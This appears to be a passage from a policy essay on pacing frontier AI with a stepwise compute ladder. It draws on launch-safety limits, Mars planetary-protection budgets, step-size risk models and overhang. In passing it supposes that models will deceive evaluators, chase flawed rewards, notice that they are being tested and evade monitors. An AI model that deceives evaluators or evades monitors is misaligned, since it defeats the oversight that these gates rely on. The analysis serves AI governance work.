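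A rocket that fails in flight can drop debris on the public. Regulators measure this danger in *expected casualties*, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if it could be repeated many times. US rules for commercial launches limit this number to 1 in 10,000 for the public as a whole, and limit the risk to any one person to 1 in a million. A launch with a 1 in 20,000 chance of hurting two people and a launch with a 1 in a million chance of hurting 100 are both exactly at the collective limit.

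Both limits apply to each launch separately, so the annual risk can grow with the number of launches without any launch breaking a rule. At 10 launches a year, all at the limit, the public faces 0.001 expected casualties a year. At 200 launches the figure is 0.02, or one casualty every 50 years on average. Someone who lives beside the launch site and faces the full individual limit at each of those 200 launches would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of death or serious injury each year. That is twice the highest annual risk of death that British nuclear inspectors accept for a member of the public, although the launch figure includes injuries.

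US military test ranges use a standard called RCC 321, which limits expected public casualties per mission and per year. The annual limit is about 30 times the mission limit, so about 30 launches at the full mission limit would reach it. A range that wanted 200 launches in a year would have to keep the average risk per launch to about a seventh of the mission limit.

A launch range needs both limits, because an annual limit alone would let it use the whole year's allowance on one very dangerous launch. If it had only a mission limit, the total risk would grow with the number of launches, as it does on a compute ladder when a council applies a fixed tolerance at every gate.

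However, the allowance renews every year. That suits rare, local accidents, but not a catastrophe that can happen only once. Scientists who worried about carrying microbes to Mars faced a similar problem and tried to set a limit that did not renew.

### One total for Mars

Living microbes carried on a spacecraft might establish themselves on another planet. Anyone who later found life there could not be sure where it came from, and the microbes from Earth might have destroyed any native life. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, a NASA account from the 1970s, called the chance to study untouched planets a "once-in-forever opportunity". The loss would be scientific and much smaller than a catastrophe on a compute ladder, but it would be irreversible, and any one of dozens of missions could cause it.

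Contamination might also spread quickly. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) write in *Contamination of Mars* that a single microbe reproducing only once a month could populate Martian soil as densely as Earth's in less than a decade if nothing else held it back. They offered this only as an illustration, but it explains why they cared about very small chances of contamination.

In the late 1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked the international scientific community to help prevent such contamination. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, soon took over the task. Its method came from an analysis by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, which COSPAR discussed in 1964 and they published in 1965.

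They began with the whole programme of exploration. They wanted a 99.9 percent chance that Mars would stay uncontaminated until scientists had completed 1,200 successful experiments there. In simplified notation, their condition was

L × s × g + n × i ≤ 0.001

Here L is the number of landings, s is the chance that a lander releases a living microbe on the surface, and g is the chance that the microbe then survives, multiplies and spreads. n is the number of flybys and orbiters, and i is the chance that each one hits the planet by accident. Nobody planned to sterilise those craft, so Sagan and Coleman counted any crash as contamination. The limit of 0.001 is about −ln(0.999), the same kind of cumulative hazard that the steps of a compute ladder produce.

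They divided the total equally between the two terms and put g at 1 in 100. This allowed each of the 30 flybys and orbiters a 1 in 60,000 chance of an accidental crash, and each of the 60 landers a 1 in 1,200 chance of releasing a microbe.

Sagan and Coleman's own limit for landers was stricter than that, at about 1 in 5,000, because of how they had counted the missions. They had assumed 20 experiments per lander, so 60 landers would carry 1,200. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, written for NASA after a meeting in December 1965, pointed out that their formula required 1,200 *successful* experiments, and that under their other assumptions fewer than one in ten would succeed. The programme would then need more than 600 landings, which the critique called unrealistic within about a decade. It also found a mistake with logarithms that had made the limits at least twice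 as loose as intended.

COSPAR's 1964 standard was similar. It allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a lander carried a single living organism, and a 3 in 100,000 chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter hit the planet. Sagan and colleagues recalled that members of a study group had each given a best guess for every term in the formula, then argued until they reached a figure. The critique considered 30 landers more plausible, and by its estimate each could have had about a 1 in 500 chance of carrying an organism without exceeding the same total risk. The planners had made the rule for each lander some 20 times stricter than their total required, largely because they overestimated how many landers there would be.

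In 1969 COSPAR limited the total chance of contaminating Mars, or any other planet important in the search for life, to no more than 1 in 1,000 during a "period of biological exploration" that would end in 1988. The end date made this budget workable because scientists expected to know by then whether Mars had life of its own, after which contamination would matter less. A compute ladder has no date after which losing control of an AI system would stop mattering.

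### From the planet to a single spacecraft

Nations received fractions of the total risk and divided them among their own missions (Tennen, 2002, *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*). The American share was 44 percent, or 0.44 in 1,000 for each planet of interest (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981, *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*). A NASA official then gave each mission an allocation based on its type and the number of flights the agency expected to make.

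Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, had an allocation of 4.5 in 100,000. Each of the two Viking missions, which landed in 1976, had 1 in 10,000, so together they took 45 percent of the American share for Mars. Hall explains that the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. Flybys and orbiters could often meet their limits with accurate guidance alone, without the expense of sterilisation.

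An allocation controls the total only if everyone keeps to it. *Planetary Contamination II*, a critique of the policy from the same period, argued that Soviet spacecraft might already have carried microbes to Mars and Venus. If so, stricter American rules would greatly raise the cost of exploration without much reducing the chance of contamination. It compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, which no country could prevent alone. Parties to a compute agreement would face the same problem if one of them trained a large model in secret.

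Precautions against contamination also had drawbacks. After a series of American Ranger probes to the Moon failed, critics partly blamed the sterilisation of their equipment, and NASA stopped sterilising lunar spacecraft in 1963. In *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, Steg and Cornell modelled both the knowledge lost to contamination and the knowledge lost when missions fail to collect data. They suggested that the contamination limits might be too strict if they held up exploration.

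To show that it was within its allocation, a mission multiplied a chain of estimates:

chance of contamination = microbes at launch × chance of surviving space × chance of reaching the planet × chance of surviving entry × chance of release × chance of growth

Each of the middle terms applies to a single microbe, and the formula is accurate only when the answer is small. Suppose a lander has 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, about the number later standards give for a typical Viking lander before sterilisation. Heating the craft cuts that to 30. For simplicity, suppose each spore has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving the trip and being released. The result then depends on the last term.

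| Chance that a released microbe grows | Without heating | With heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (recommended for Mars in 1970) | 0.3 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion (upper figure for most of the Martian surface in 1978) | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 100 billion |

An unheated lander exceeds Viking's limit of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of 3,000 under the 1970 estimate, while a heated one meets the limit. Under the 1978 estimate, even the unheated lander is well within the limit, so sterilisation looks like a waste of money.

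Most of the other terms could be studied. Technicians could count spores on a sample of surfaces, and researchers fractured and sandblasted contaminated pellets to see how many microbes survived. But nobody had a Martian environment in which to test whether microbes would grow. Estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as a factor of 10 billion between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*.

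North, Judd and Pezier (1974), in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, tried to improve the calculation by using more detailed information about the microbes instead of one average for all of them. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* reports the resulting estimate, a risk of 6 in a million for each Viking lander, or about a seventeenth of the limit. That is reassuring if the estimates of microbial growth were sound, but adding detail to the model could not make up for the missing observations.

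### Why COSPAR dropped the total

In 1967, Sagan and colleagues thought several of the numbers were uncertain by a factor of 100 or more, and concluded that anyone who wanted looser standards should bear the burden of proof. They also refused to treat a small combined risk as zero "when the stakes are very high".

In 1978 a committee of the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, concluded instead from the same lack of knowledge that it was "inappropriate" to assign probabilities to things scientists did not understand even in outline. It nevertheless gave NASA some, including a chance of growth below 1 in 100 trillion for the outer planets. Barengoltz and colleagues explain that it did so only because NASA had committed itself to showing mathematically that every mission complied. At that figure, no mission to those planets could exceed its allocation. In effect, the committee had chosen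 the figure to match its judgment that these missions were safe.

Barengoltz and colleagues, several of whom worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed dropping the limit on total risk. Besides the uncertainty about growth, they objected that each mission's share depended on a forecast of how many more would fly. NASA had planned around frequent trips to Mars, but by 1981 it expected no more until the 1990s. Projects were also negotiating special values and asking for waivers. The group argued that the scientists' judgement would be easier to apply if NASA translated it directly into procedures.

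The apparent danger had shrunk as well. The Viking landers found no organic matter in the soil and no liquid water, and most scientists concluded that chemistry explained the seemingly positive results of two experiments designed to detect life. It is hard to say whether COSPAR gave up its budget more because the method was poor or because Mars looked less hospitable. If Viking had found warm, wet soil, COSPAR might have been much less willing to drop a limit of 1 in 1,000, even if it could only estimate the risk badly.

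COSPAR adopted the new approach in 1984. It now sorts missions by destination and what they will do there. By the early 2000s the categories were roughly as follows.

| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Venus, the Moon and some asteroids | None |
| II | Comets and the giant planets | Documents recording the plan and any impact |
| III | Flybys and some orbiters of Mars and Jupiter's moon Europa | Clean assembly and a limited chance of impact |
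| IV | Landers, and some orbiters, at Mars and Europa | Limits on microbes aboard, with sterilisation in some cases |
| V | Missions that return to Earth | Sterile or sealed samples, unless scientists consider them safe |

A project can find its category without estimating whether microbes will grow, and an inspector can check whether technicians worked in a clean room. But nobody adds up the risk across missions. Tennen notes that the 1984 rules removed the overall limit on the probability of contamination.

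### The numbers that survived

The rules that the National Academies described in 2006 still included several numerical limits. An ordinary Mars lander could carry at most 300 spores per square metre and 300,000 in total on its surfaces. A lander that would look for living organisms, or visit places where microbes from Earth might grow, had to be about 10,000 times cleaner, with the equivalent of 30 surface spores. Orbiters less clean than an ordinary lander needed a 99 percent chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95 percent chance of staying there for 50. Europa probably has an ocean beneath its ice, and COSPAR still required each mission there to keep the chance of contaminating that ocean below 1 in 10,000.

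The spore limits did not fully solve the old problem. The National Academies point out that anyone who sets a maximum number of spores to keep contamination unlikely is making an unstated assumption about growth. The standard test counts only spores that survive heating and then grow in a laboratory within three days. Such methods can miss as many as 99 percent of the microbes in a population. Inspectors can repeat the count and agree on it, but it is only loosely related to the danger.

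The exploration period also changed, from a fixed stretch of years shared by all missions to a separate 50-year period starting at each launch. If ten orbiters each have a 5 percent chance of hitting Mars within 50 years, the chance that at least one does so is 40 percent, even though each orbiter meets the rule. Most impacts might do no harm, but the rule no longer sets a limit on their number.

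## Are many small steps safer than a few large ones?

COSPAR had to forecast how many spacecraft nations would send to Mars, but a council overseeing a compute ladder can choose the number of steps. With smaller steps, evaluators have less to extrapolate at each gate, but there are more gates, each with its own chance of error, and the escalation probably takes more years. Economists have studied the closely related question of whether faster or slower technological progress makes a catastrophe less likely.

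### How speed changes the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology, so each level's risk is its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. Suppose models at one level carry a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and the next level brings defences that remove the danger. A world that stays at the first level for ten years incurs a risk of about 2 percent, and one that moves on after five years incurs about 1 percent. Over a whole climb, the cumulative hazard is

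∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through it. Because speed is in the denominator, a faster climb through the same levels lowers the total.

Stopping eventually leads to catastrophe in this model, because the hazard rate then never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one standoff would presumably end in nuclear war.

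In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to earlier studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, growth can reduce risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and making societies richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

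This result assumes that safety speeds up along with everything else. The 2024 version gives a counterexample in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that depends only on time, falling as 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is finite and the world may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. A compute ladder resembles this case, since its purpose is to hold AI back while alignment research, security and treaties catch up. The state-risk model is therefore a good argument against staying at a dangerous level for no reason, but a weak argument for skipping work that would make the next level safer.

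In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. Delay changes only when the catastrophe happens, as in Bostrom's minefield. The only way to lower the risk is to skip some experiments.

Rushing may also make experiments more dangerous, for instance because a laboratory starts the next one before it has understood the last. If the yearly hazard grows with the square of the pace, a world that moves twice as fast faces four times the hazard for half as long, so its total risk doubles. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary that quotes the December 2025 version, reports that faster growth adds risk when the hazard curves upward in this way, and that the best growth rate is then finite but above zero. The safest pace is therefore somewhere in between, because going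 slower adds state risk and going faster adds step risk.

### An illustrative model of step size

Step size involves a similar trade-off. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let d be the size of a step in factors of ten, so that d is 1 for a tenfold increase in compute and 0.30 for a doubling. Each step carries a risk of

a·d^k + c

The first term is the risk of the jump itself, where a is the jump risk of a tenfold step and k determines how fast that risk grows with the size of the step. The second term, c, is a fixed risk that comes with every gate, however small the increase. It includes evaluators' mistakes and the state risk that accrues during the evaluation. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, for example, six months of evaluation adds 0.05 percent.

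A climb of length L takes L/d steps, so the total is approximately

(L/d) × (a·d^k + c) = L(a·d^(k−1) + c/d)

If k is above 1, larger steps increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at

d = (c/(a(k − 1)))^(1/k)

The illustrative ladder from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP spans four orders of magnitude (L = 4). Suppose a tenfold jump carries a 2 percent risk (a = 0.02), each gate adds a fixed risk of 0.1 percent (c = 0.001), and k = 2. The jump risk of a tenfold step is then about 11 times that of a doubling, though the step is only 3.3 times as large on a log scale. Cumulative risk is lowest with steps of about 0.22 orders of magnitude, each of which multiplies compute by about 1.7.

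| Equal steps | Increase at each step | Risk from the jumps | Fixed risk of the gates | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 times | 8.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 3.7 times | 4.6% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| 14 | 1.9 times | 2.3% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 18 | 1.7 times | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 40 | 1.26 times | 0.8% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 80 | 1.12 times | 0.4% | 8.0% | 8.4% |

The total risk barely changes between 14 and 18 steps, so a council that doubled compute at each step would add almost no risk. Taking far too few or far too many steps more than doubles the risk.

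At the best step size, each gate accepts a risk of about 0.2 percent, half of which is fixed regardless of step size. If a council tightened its per-step tolerance to 0.105 percent, developers could meet it only by limiting each step to a 1.12-fold increase in compute. That would take 80 gates and raise the total risk to 8.4 percent, even though each step would be less risky. At a tolerance below 0.1 percent, the council could never approve a step, because the fixed risk alone would exceed the limit.

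If k is 1, the jump risk depends only on the total increase in compute, as in the earlier example of a developer who split a 10 percent risk into ever smaller requests. Smaller steps then bring no benefit, and every extra gate adds c. With the same numbers, the total risk is 8.1 percent for one jump and 16 percent for 80 steps. If c is 0 and k is above 1, the total risk falls toward zero as the steps shrink. That seems implausible, since it would mean that the parties could safely reach any level of compute by taking tiny steps.

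The best step size is less sensitive to k once k is well above 1. It is a 1.6-fold increase at k = 1.5 and about a doubling at k = 3, although the total risk falls from 5.6 percent to 2.1 percent. The fixed risk, c, affects the best step size more. If better evaluation cut c to 0.01 percent, the best ladder would have about 57 steps and a total risk of 1.1 percent. If c were 1 percent, the best step would be a fivefold increase, with a total risk of 11 percent. A council with poor tests may therefore do better with fewer gates, even though it also has the most to fear from a large jump.

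### Does a small step give warning of the next?

Nobody has measured k for AI. Whether it is above 1 depends largely on whether evaluators can find signs of a danger in models below the scale at which it appears.

Suppose again that a 10 percent risk lies at a single unknown threshold, equally likely to be anywhere on the climb. Without any warning, step size doesn't change the total risk. But suppose models within one doubling below the threshold behave strangely, perhaps by attempting clumsy deceptions, and evaluators always notice and stop the climb. If each step is a doubling, the parties always get the warning in time. With tenfold steps, they get it only if the threshold lies in the lowest 30 percent of a step, so the total risk is 7 percent. Small steps are safer here because of the early sign and the council's response to it. If the first systems able to deceive evaluators deceive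 them well, small steps lose much of that advantage.

The formula also treats a tenfold increase as equally dangerous at every level of compute. That would be easier to defend if capability had a unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a measure of AI on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. A council can make its steps equal in FLOP, benchmark scores or prediction error, but it can't make them equal in capability.

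The available measures mostly show progress speeding up or slowing down rather than leaping. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Both analyses connect the change with reasoning models, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. So the acceleration probably came from a change in training methods, and a council that watched only the amount of compute might have missed it.

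Prediction error has followed a different course. A language model learns to predict text during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, OpenAI's recovery is a small example of what might happen when a cap is lifted.

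Even with a smooth curve, the council would be unsure which capabilities come next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" within a particular range of loss that OpenAI's models have not yet reached. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as admitting that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's curve.

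### Castle Bravo

A step can be small by the measure planners track but large in a way they have overlooked, as a nuclear test in 1954 shows. On 1 March, the United States exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that the more common one, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. It reacted too, and greatly increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

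Bravo was a step down in expected yield from Ivy Mike, a 1952 test that released about 10 megatons. But Mike had used liquid deuterium, and Bravo was the first large American test of a solid lithium fuel. A council that approved tests by yield alone would have seen no reason to worry.

The comparison with AI is loose, because physicists could measure the yield, find the mistake and correct it before later tests. But it suggests that a gate review should cover what is new about a training run as well as its size. A run that uses the same FLOP as the last one but a new training method might deserve more scrutiny than one that doubles the FLOP with the old method.

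### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

New methods can also raise *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, while the cap stays the same. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the FLOP, a developer at the cap can train a model that would previously have needed three times the cap, without passing through any gate.

This already affects the illustrative ladder. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. The ladder's starting cap, its strictest, would have allowed those models. California's and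 New York's AI laws also use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold, and Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a limit ten times lower.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because computers too small for inspectors to monitor might soon be dangerous. A reply in the same thread points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Its writer guesses that methods introduced in 2026 multiplied the value of each FLOP by about three, in which case a model at the level of Fable 5.0 might still need about 10^26. Compute limits could then still bind at the top, although they would bind less every year.

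Algorithmic progress has a large effect in the step-size model. Suppose algorithms triple the value of compute in the year between two gates. Even if the cap stays the same, applying them is a threefold effective step, with a jump risk of about 0.46 percent that the council never voted on. If the council also approves a doubling, the effective step is sixfold and its jump risk is 1.2 percent, nearly seven times the 0.18 percent the council thought it was accepting. Over fourteen such yearly steps, the approximate total risk is 18 percent instead of 3.7 percent. To allow a true doubling after such a year, the council would have to lower the cap on raw FLOP by a third.

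A compute cap may do little to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. The requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations double every year, so a cap would have some effect, but Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. AI systems now also help to find algorithmic improvements. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week examination of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate is rough, ranging from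 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

Some algorithms also work better at larger scales, so a step in raw compute can be a larger step in effective compute even without new algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer matched an LSTM given six times as much compute. At about 10^17 FLOP, it matched one given 28 times as much. Measured by the LSTM compute needed to match the Transformer, that hundredfold increase in FLOP was an increase of more than 450 times.

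### Limits on prediction error

A council could avoid adjusting for algorithmic progress by limiting the loss a model reaches in pretraining instead of the compute used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing developers by *perplexity*, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Better algorithms and more compute both lower perplexity, so it reflects both. He proposes "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He hopes further limits would follow, which would form a ladder with steps measured in loss instead of FLOP.

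The disagreement is mostly about how much a model's loss leaves out. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but names three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (137 against 149). A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

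Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse and lose almost nothing, because customers don't pay for it, whereas making a finished product look weaker would usually mean making it worse. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to train smaller models much harder with reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. One flawed reward among thousands of training tasks can teach a model to chase scores. Automated tests of four recent Anthropic models provide some support for this objection, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

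Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, make a similar complaint about gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Even honest developers split text into units of different lengths, so the raw perplexity figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable. Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI staff quickly replied that it would be easy to adjust for this.

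Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They think companies would notice gross cheating and could amend the standard, and that a limit that omits reinforcement learning is incomplete but still useful. They may be right about a voluntary slowdown of a few months, where any delay helps. A ladder that has to last for years needs more, since developers could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic itself suggests keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitors and how much they speed up AI research.

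### Dry tinder

Any cap also creates an *overhang*, the amount by which developers could quickly raise capability if the cap ended. Chips accumulate and researchers find better methods while the parties wait at a gate, so a longer wait allows a larger jump if the agreement collapses.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to Plan A, which would pause progress in AI software around 2030 but let compute keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A is meant to prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster.

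| If the deal collapses in | Extra compute | Speed of the explosion | One that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 times | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

More companies and countries would also have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion. Each might fear that another would go first, which makes the pause less stable. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the pause. If an unregulated explosion was 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much to the risk. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and kept the risk of extinction to 10 percent, the stockpile could raise that risk far higher.

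Plan A relies on deterrence to prevent such a breakdown. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres. Forethought doubts that inspectors would detect cheating within days, or that a government would act in time. It is most worried that the honest side would be unwilling to retaliate, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return, whereas in nuclear deterrence the fear of retaliation discourages the initial attack.

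Forethought tentatively prefers to stop building chips and let software improve slowly instead. That would leave less hardware idle, and the parties could add compute later if software proved the more dangerous route, whereas few governments would agree to demolish data centres they had already built. However, software secrets leak more easily to hidden projects. Larger models that reason in readable text may also be safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning people can't read. On Forethought's view, compute steps should perhaps come after software steps.

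AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* replies more generally that a cap causes a later surge only if the parties suddenly abandon or evade it and developers can then catch up to where they would have been. A gradually rising cap makes that sudden release less likely. Catching up may also be harder than it looks, because developers learn from each run. A team would do better at a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Larsen and colleagues add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that slowing does net harm only if the harm from the later surge exceeds the benefit of the delay.

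In the step-size model, the harm depends on where on the ladder the agreement fails. If it collapses at the bottom and developers can jump all four factors of ten at once, the jump carries a 32 percent risk. If it collapses halfway, the remaining jump carries an 8 percent risk. If the agreement has a 10 percent chance of collapsing at a random point on the climb, the overhang adds about one percentage point to the total risk of 3.6 percent. These figures assume that chips and algorithms do not advance beyond what the full ladder would have allowed. If they do, a long wait near the bottom could easily be the most dangerous part of a slow climb.

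## How could a total be divided among an unknown number of steps?

The safest number of steps depends on quantities that nobody has measured, so the parties probably can't fix it when they sign an agreement. They could still set a total risk budget, B, for the whole ladder, say 1 percent. The council would then need a rule for how much of B each gate may use, without knowing how many gates there will be.

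By Boole's inequality, any set of shares that adds up to no more than B keeps the cumulative risk within B, even if failures at different gates are related. Many rules meet this condition, and they differ in which steps get the strictest limits.

### Equal and shrinking shares

The simplest rule gives each of n steps an equal share, B/n. With 14 steps, each gets 0.071 percent. If the ladder turns out to have 20 steps, the council has no budget left for the last six. If it has only seven, half the budget goes unused, and developers have taken precautions that the agreement did not require.

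The shares have to shrink if the ladder's length is unknown. The council could give gate k a share of B/2^k, which is half the budget at the first gate, a quarter at the second and so on. Or it could use 6B/(π²k²), which also adds up to B because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Under either rule, the shares never total more than B, however long the ladder is.

| Rule, for a total of 1 percent | Gate 1 | Gate 5 | Gate 10 | Gate 14 | Total after 14 gates |
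|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 14 gates | 0.071% | 0.071% | 0.071% | 0.071% | 1% |
| B/2^k | 0.5% | 0.031% | 0.001% | 0.00006% | Almost 1% |
| 6B/(π²k²) | 0.61% | 0.024% | 0.006% | 0.003% | 0.96% |
| A tenth of whatever is left | 0.1% | 0.066% | 0.039% | 0.025% | 0.77% |

The third rule allows a hundred times more risk at the first gate than at the tenth, where the limit is about 1 in 16,000. But the tenth model would be far more capable than the first and harder to assess, so the rule is strictest where the council is least able to tell whether a developer has met it. Statisticians face a milder version of this problem when they test a growing list of treatments. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out that a shrinking series removes the need to know the number of tests, but makes it harder for later tests to detect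 a real effect.

Under the last rule in the table, the shares shrink slowly, the budget never quite runs out, and whatever one gate leaves unused stays available for the next. The council could also deliberately save allowance for later gates. For example, it could allow 0.01 percent at each of the first nine gates and 0.15 percent at each of the next five, which would leave 0.16 percent for all the gates after that. If the number of gates is unlimited, the shares must eventually shrink toward zero, but they don't have to start shrinking at the first gate.

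### Spending risk where safety costs most

The council might instead look for the cheapest way to stay within the total. Let C_i(r_i) be the cost, in money, research and delay, of holding the risk at gate i down to r_i. Suppose a small further cut in risk costs more at gate 3 than at gate 1. The council can then allow slightly more risk at gate 3 and the same amount less at gate 1, which saves money without changing the total. It can go on making such trades until the marginal cost of cutting risk is the same at every gate:

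−C_i′(r_i) = λ

Here λ is one number for the whole ladder. To get actual shares, suppose that each e-fold cut in risk at gate i (dividing it by about 2.7) costs w_i. The marginal cost is then w_i/r_i, so r_i = w_i/λ. Since the shares must add up to B,

r_i = B × w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

Three steps with weights of 1, 2 and 7 would get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 percent. If each step would carry a 10 percent risk without precautions, this division costs 31 units in total, where one unit is the cost of cutting the risk at the first gate by a factor of e. Equal shares would cost 34 units, and swapping the first and third steps' shares would cost 43. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable choice for a council that doesn't know the weights.

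One objection to this rule is that it allows the most risk at the steps that are hardest to make safe. On a compute ladder those are probably the highest steps, where the council's estimates are also least reliable. If evaluators underestimate the third step's risk by a factor of three, the true total is 2.4 percent under the cost-minimising rule and 1.7 percent under equal shares. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate how hard their next step is to make safe.

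The calculation also assumes that the parties will take all three steps. If the third is very expensive to make safe, they might do better to skip it and leave the whole 1 percent for the other two. I would be more comfortable with a cost-minimising rule if it also set a ceiling on the risk of any single step.

 A ceiling would limit the damage from a single bad estimate, though it would raise the total cost.

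The weights of later steps will be uncertain too, but the council can divide the remainder again at each gate. Suppose that after the first step it learns of a second step with a weight of 7. It would divide the remaining 0.9 percent among weights of 2, 7 and 7, giving shares of about 0.11, 0.39 and 0.39 percent.

Engineers face a similar problem when they plan a robot's route. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, considered an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor. It gets better data closer to the bottom, but currents may push it into the ground. Its operators want to limit the chance of losing it over the whole mission. Ono and Williams set a limit because it is hard to value a scientific discovery and the loss of the vehicle on the same scale. Planning under such a limit is called *chance-constrained*.

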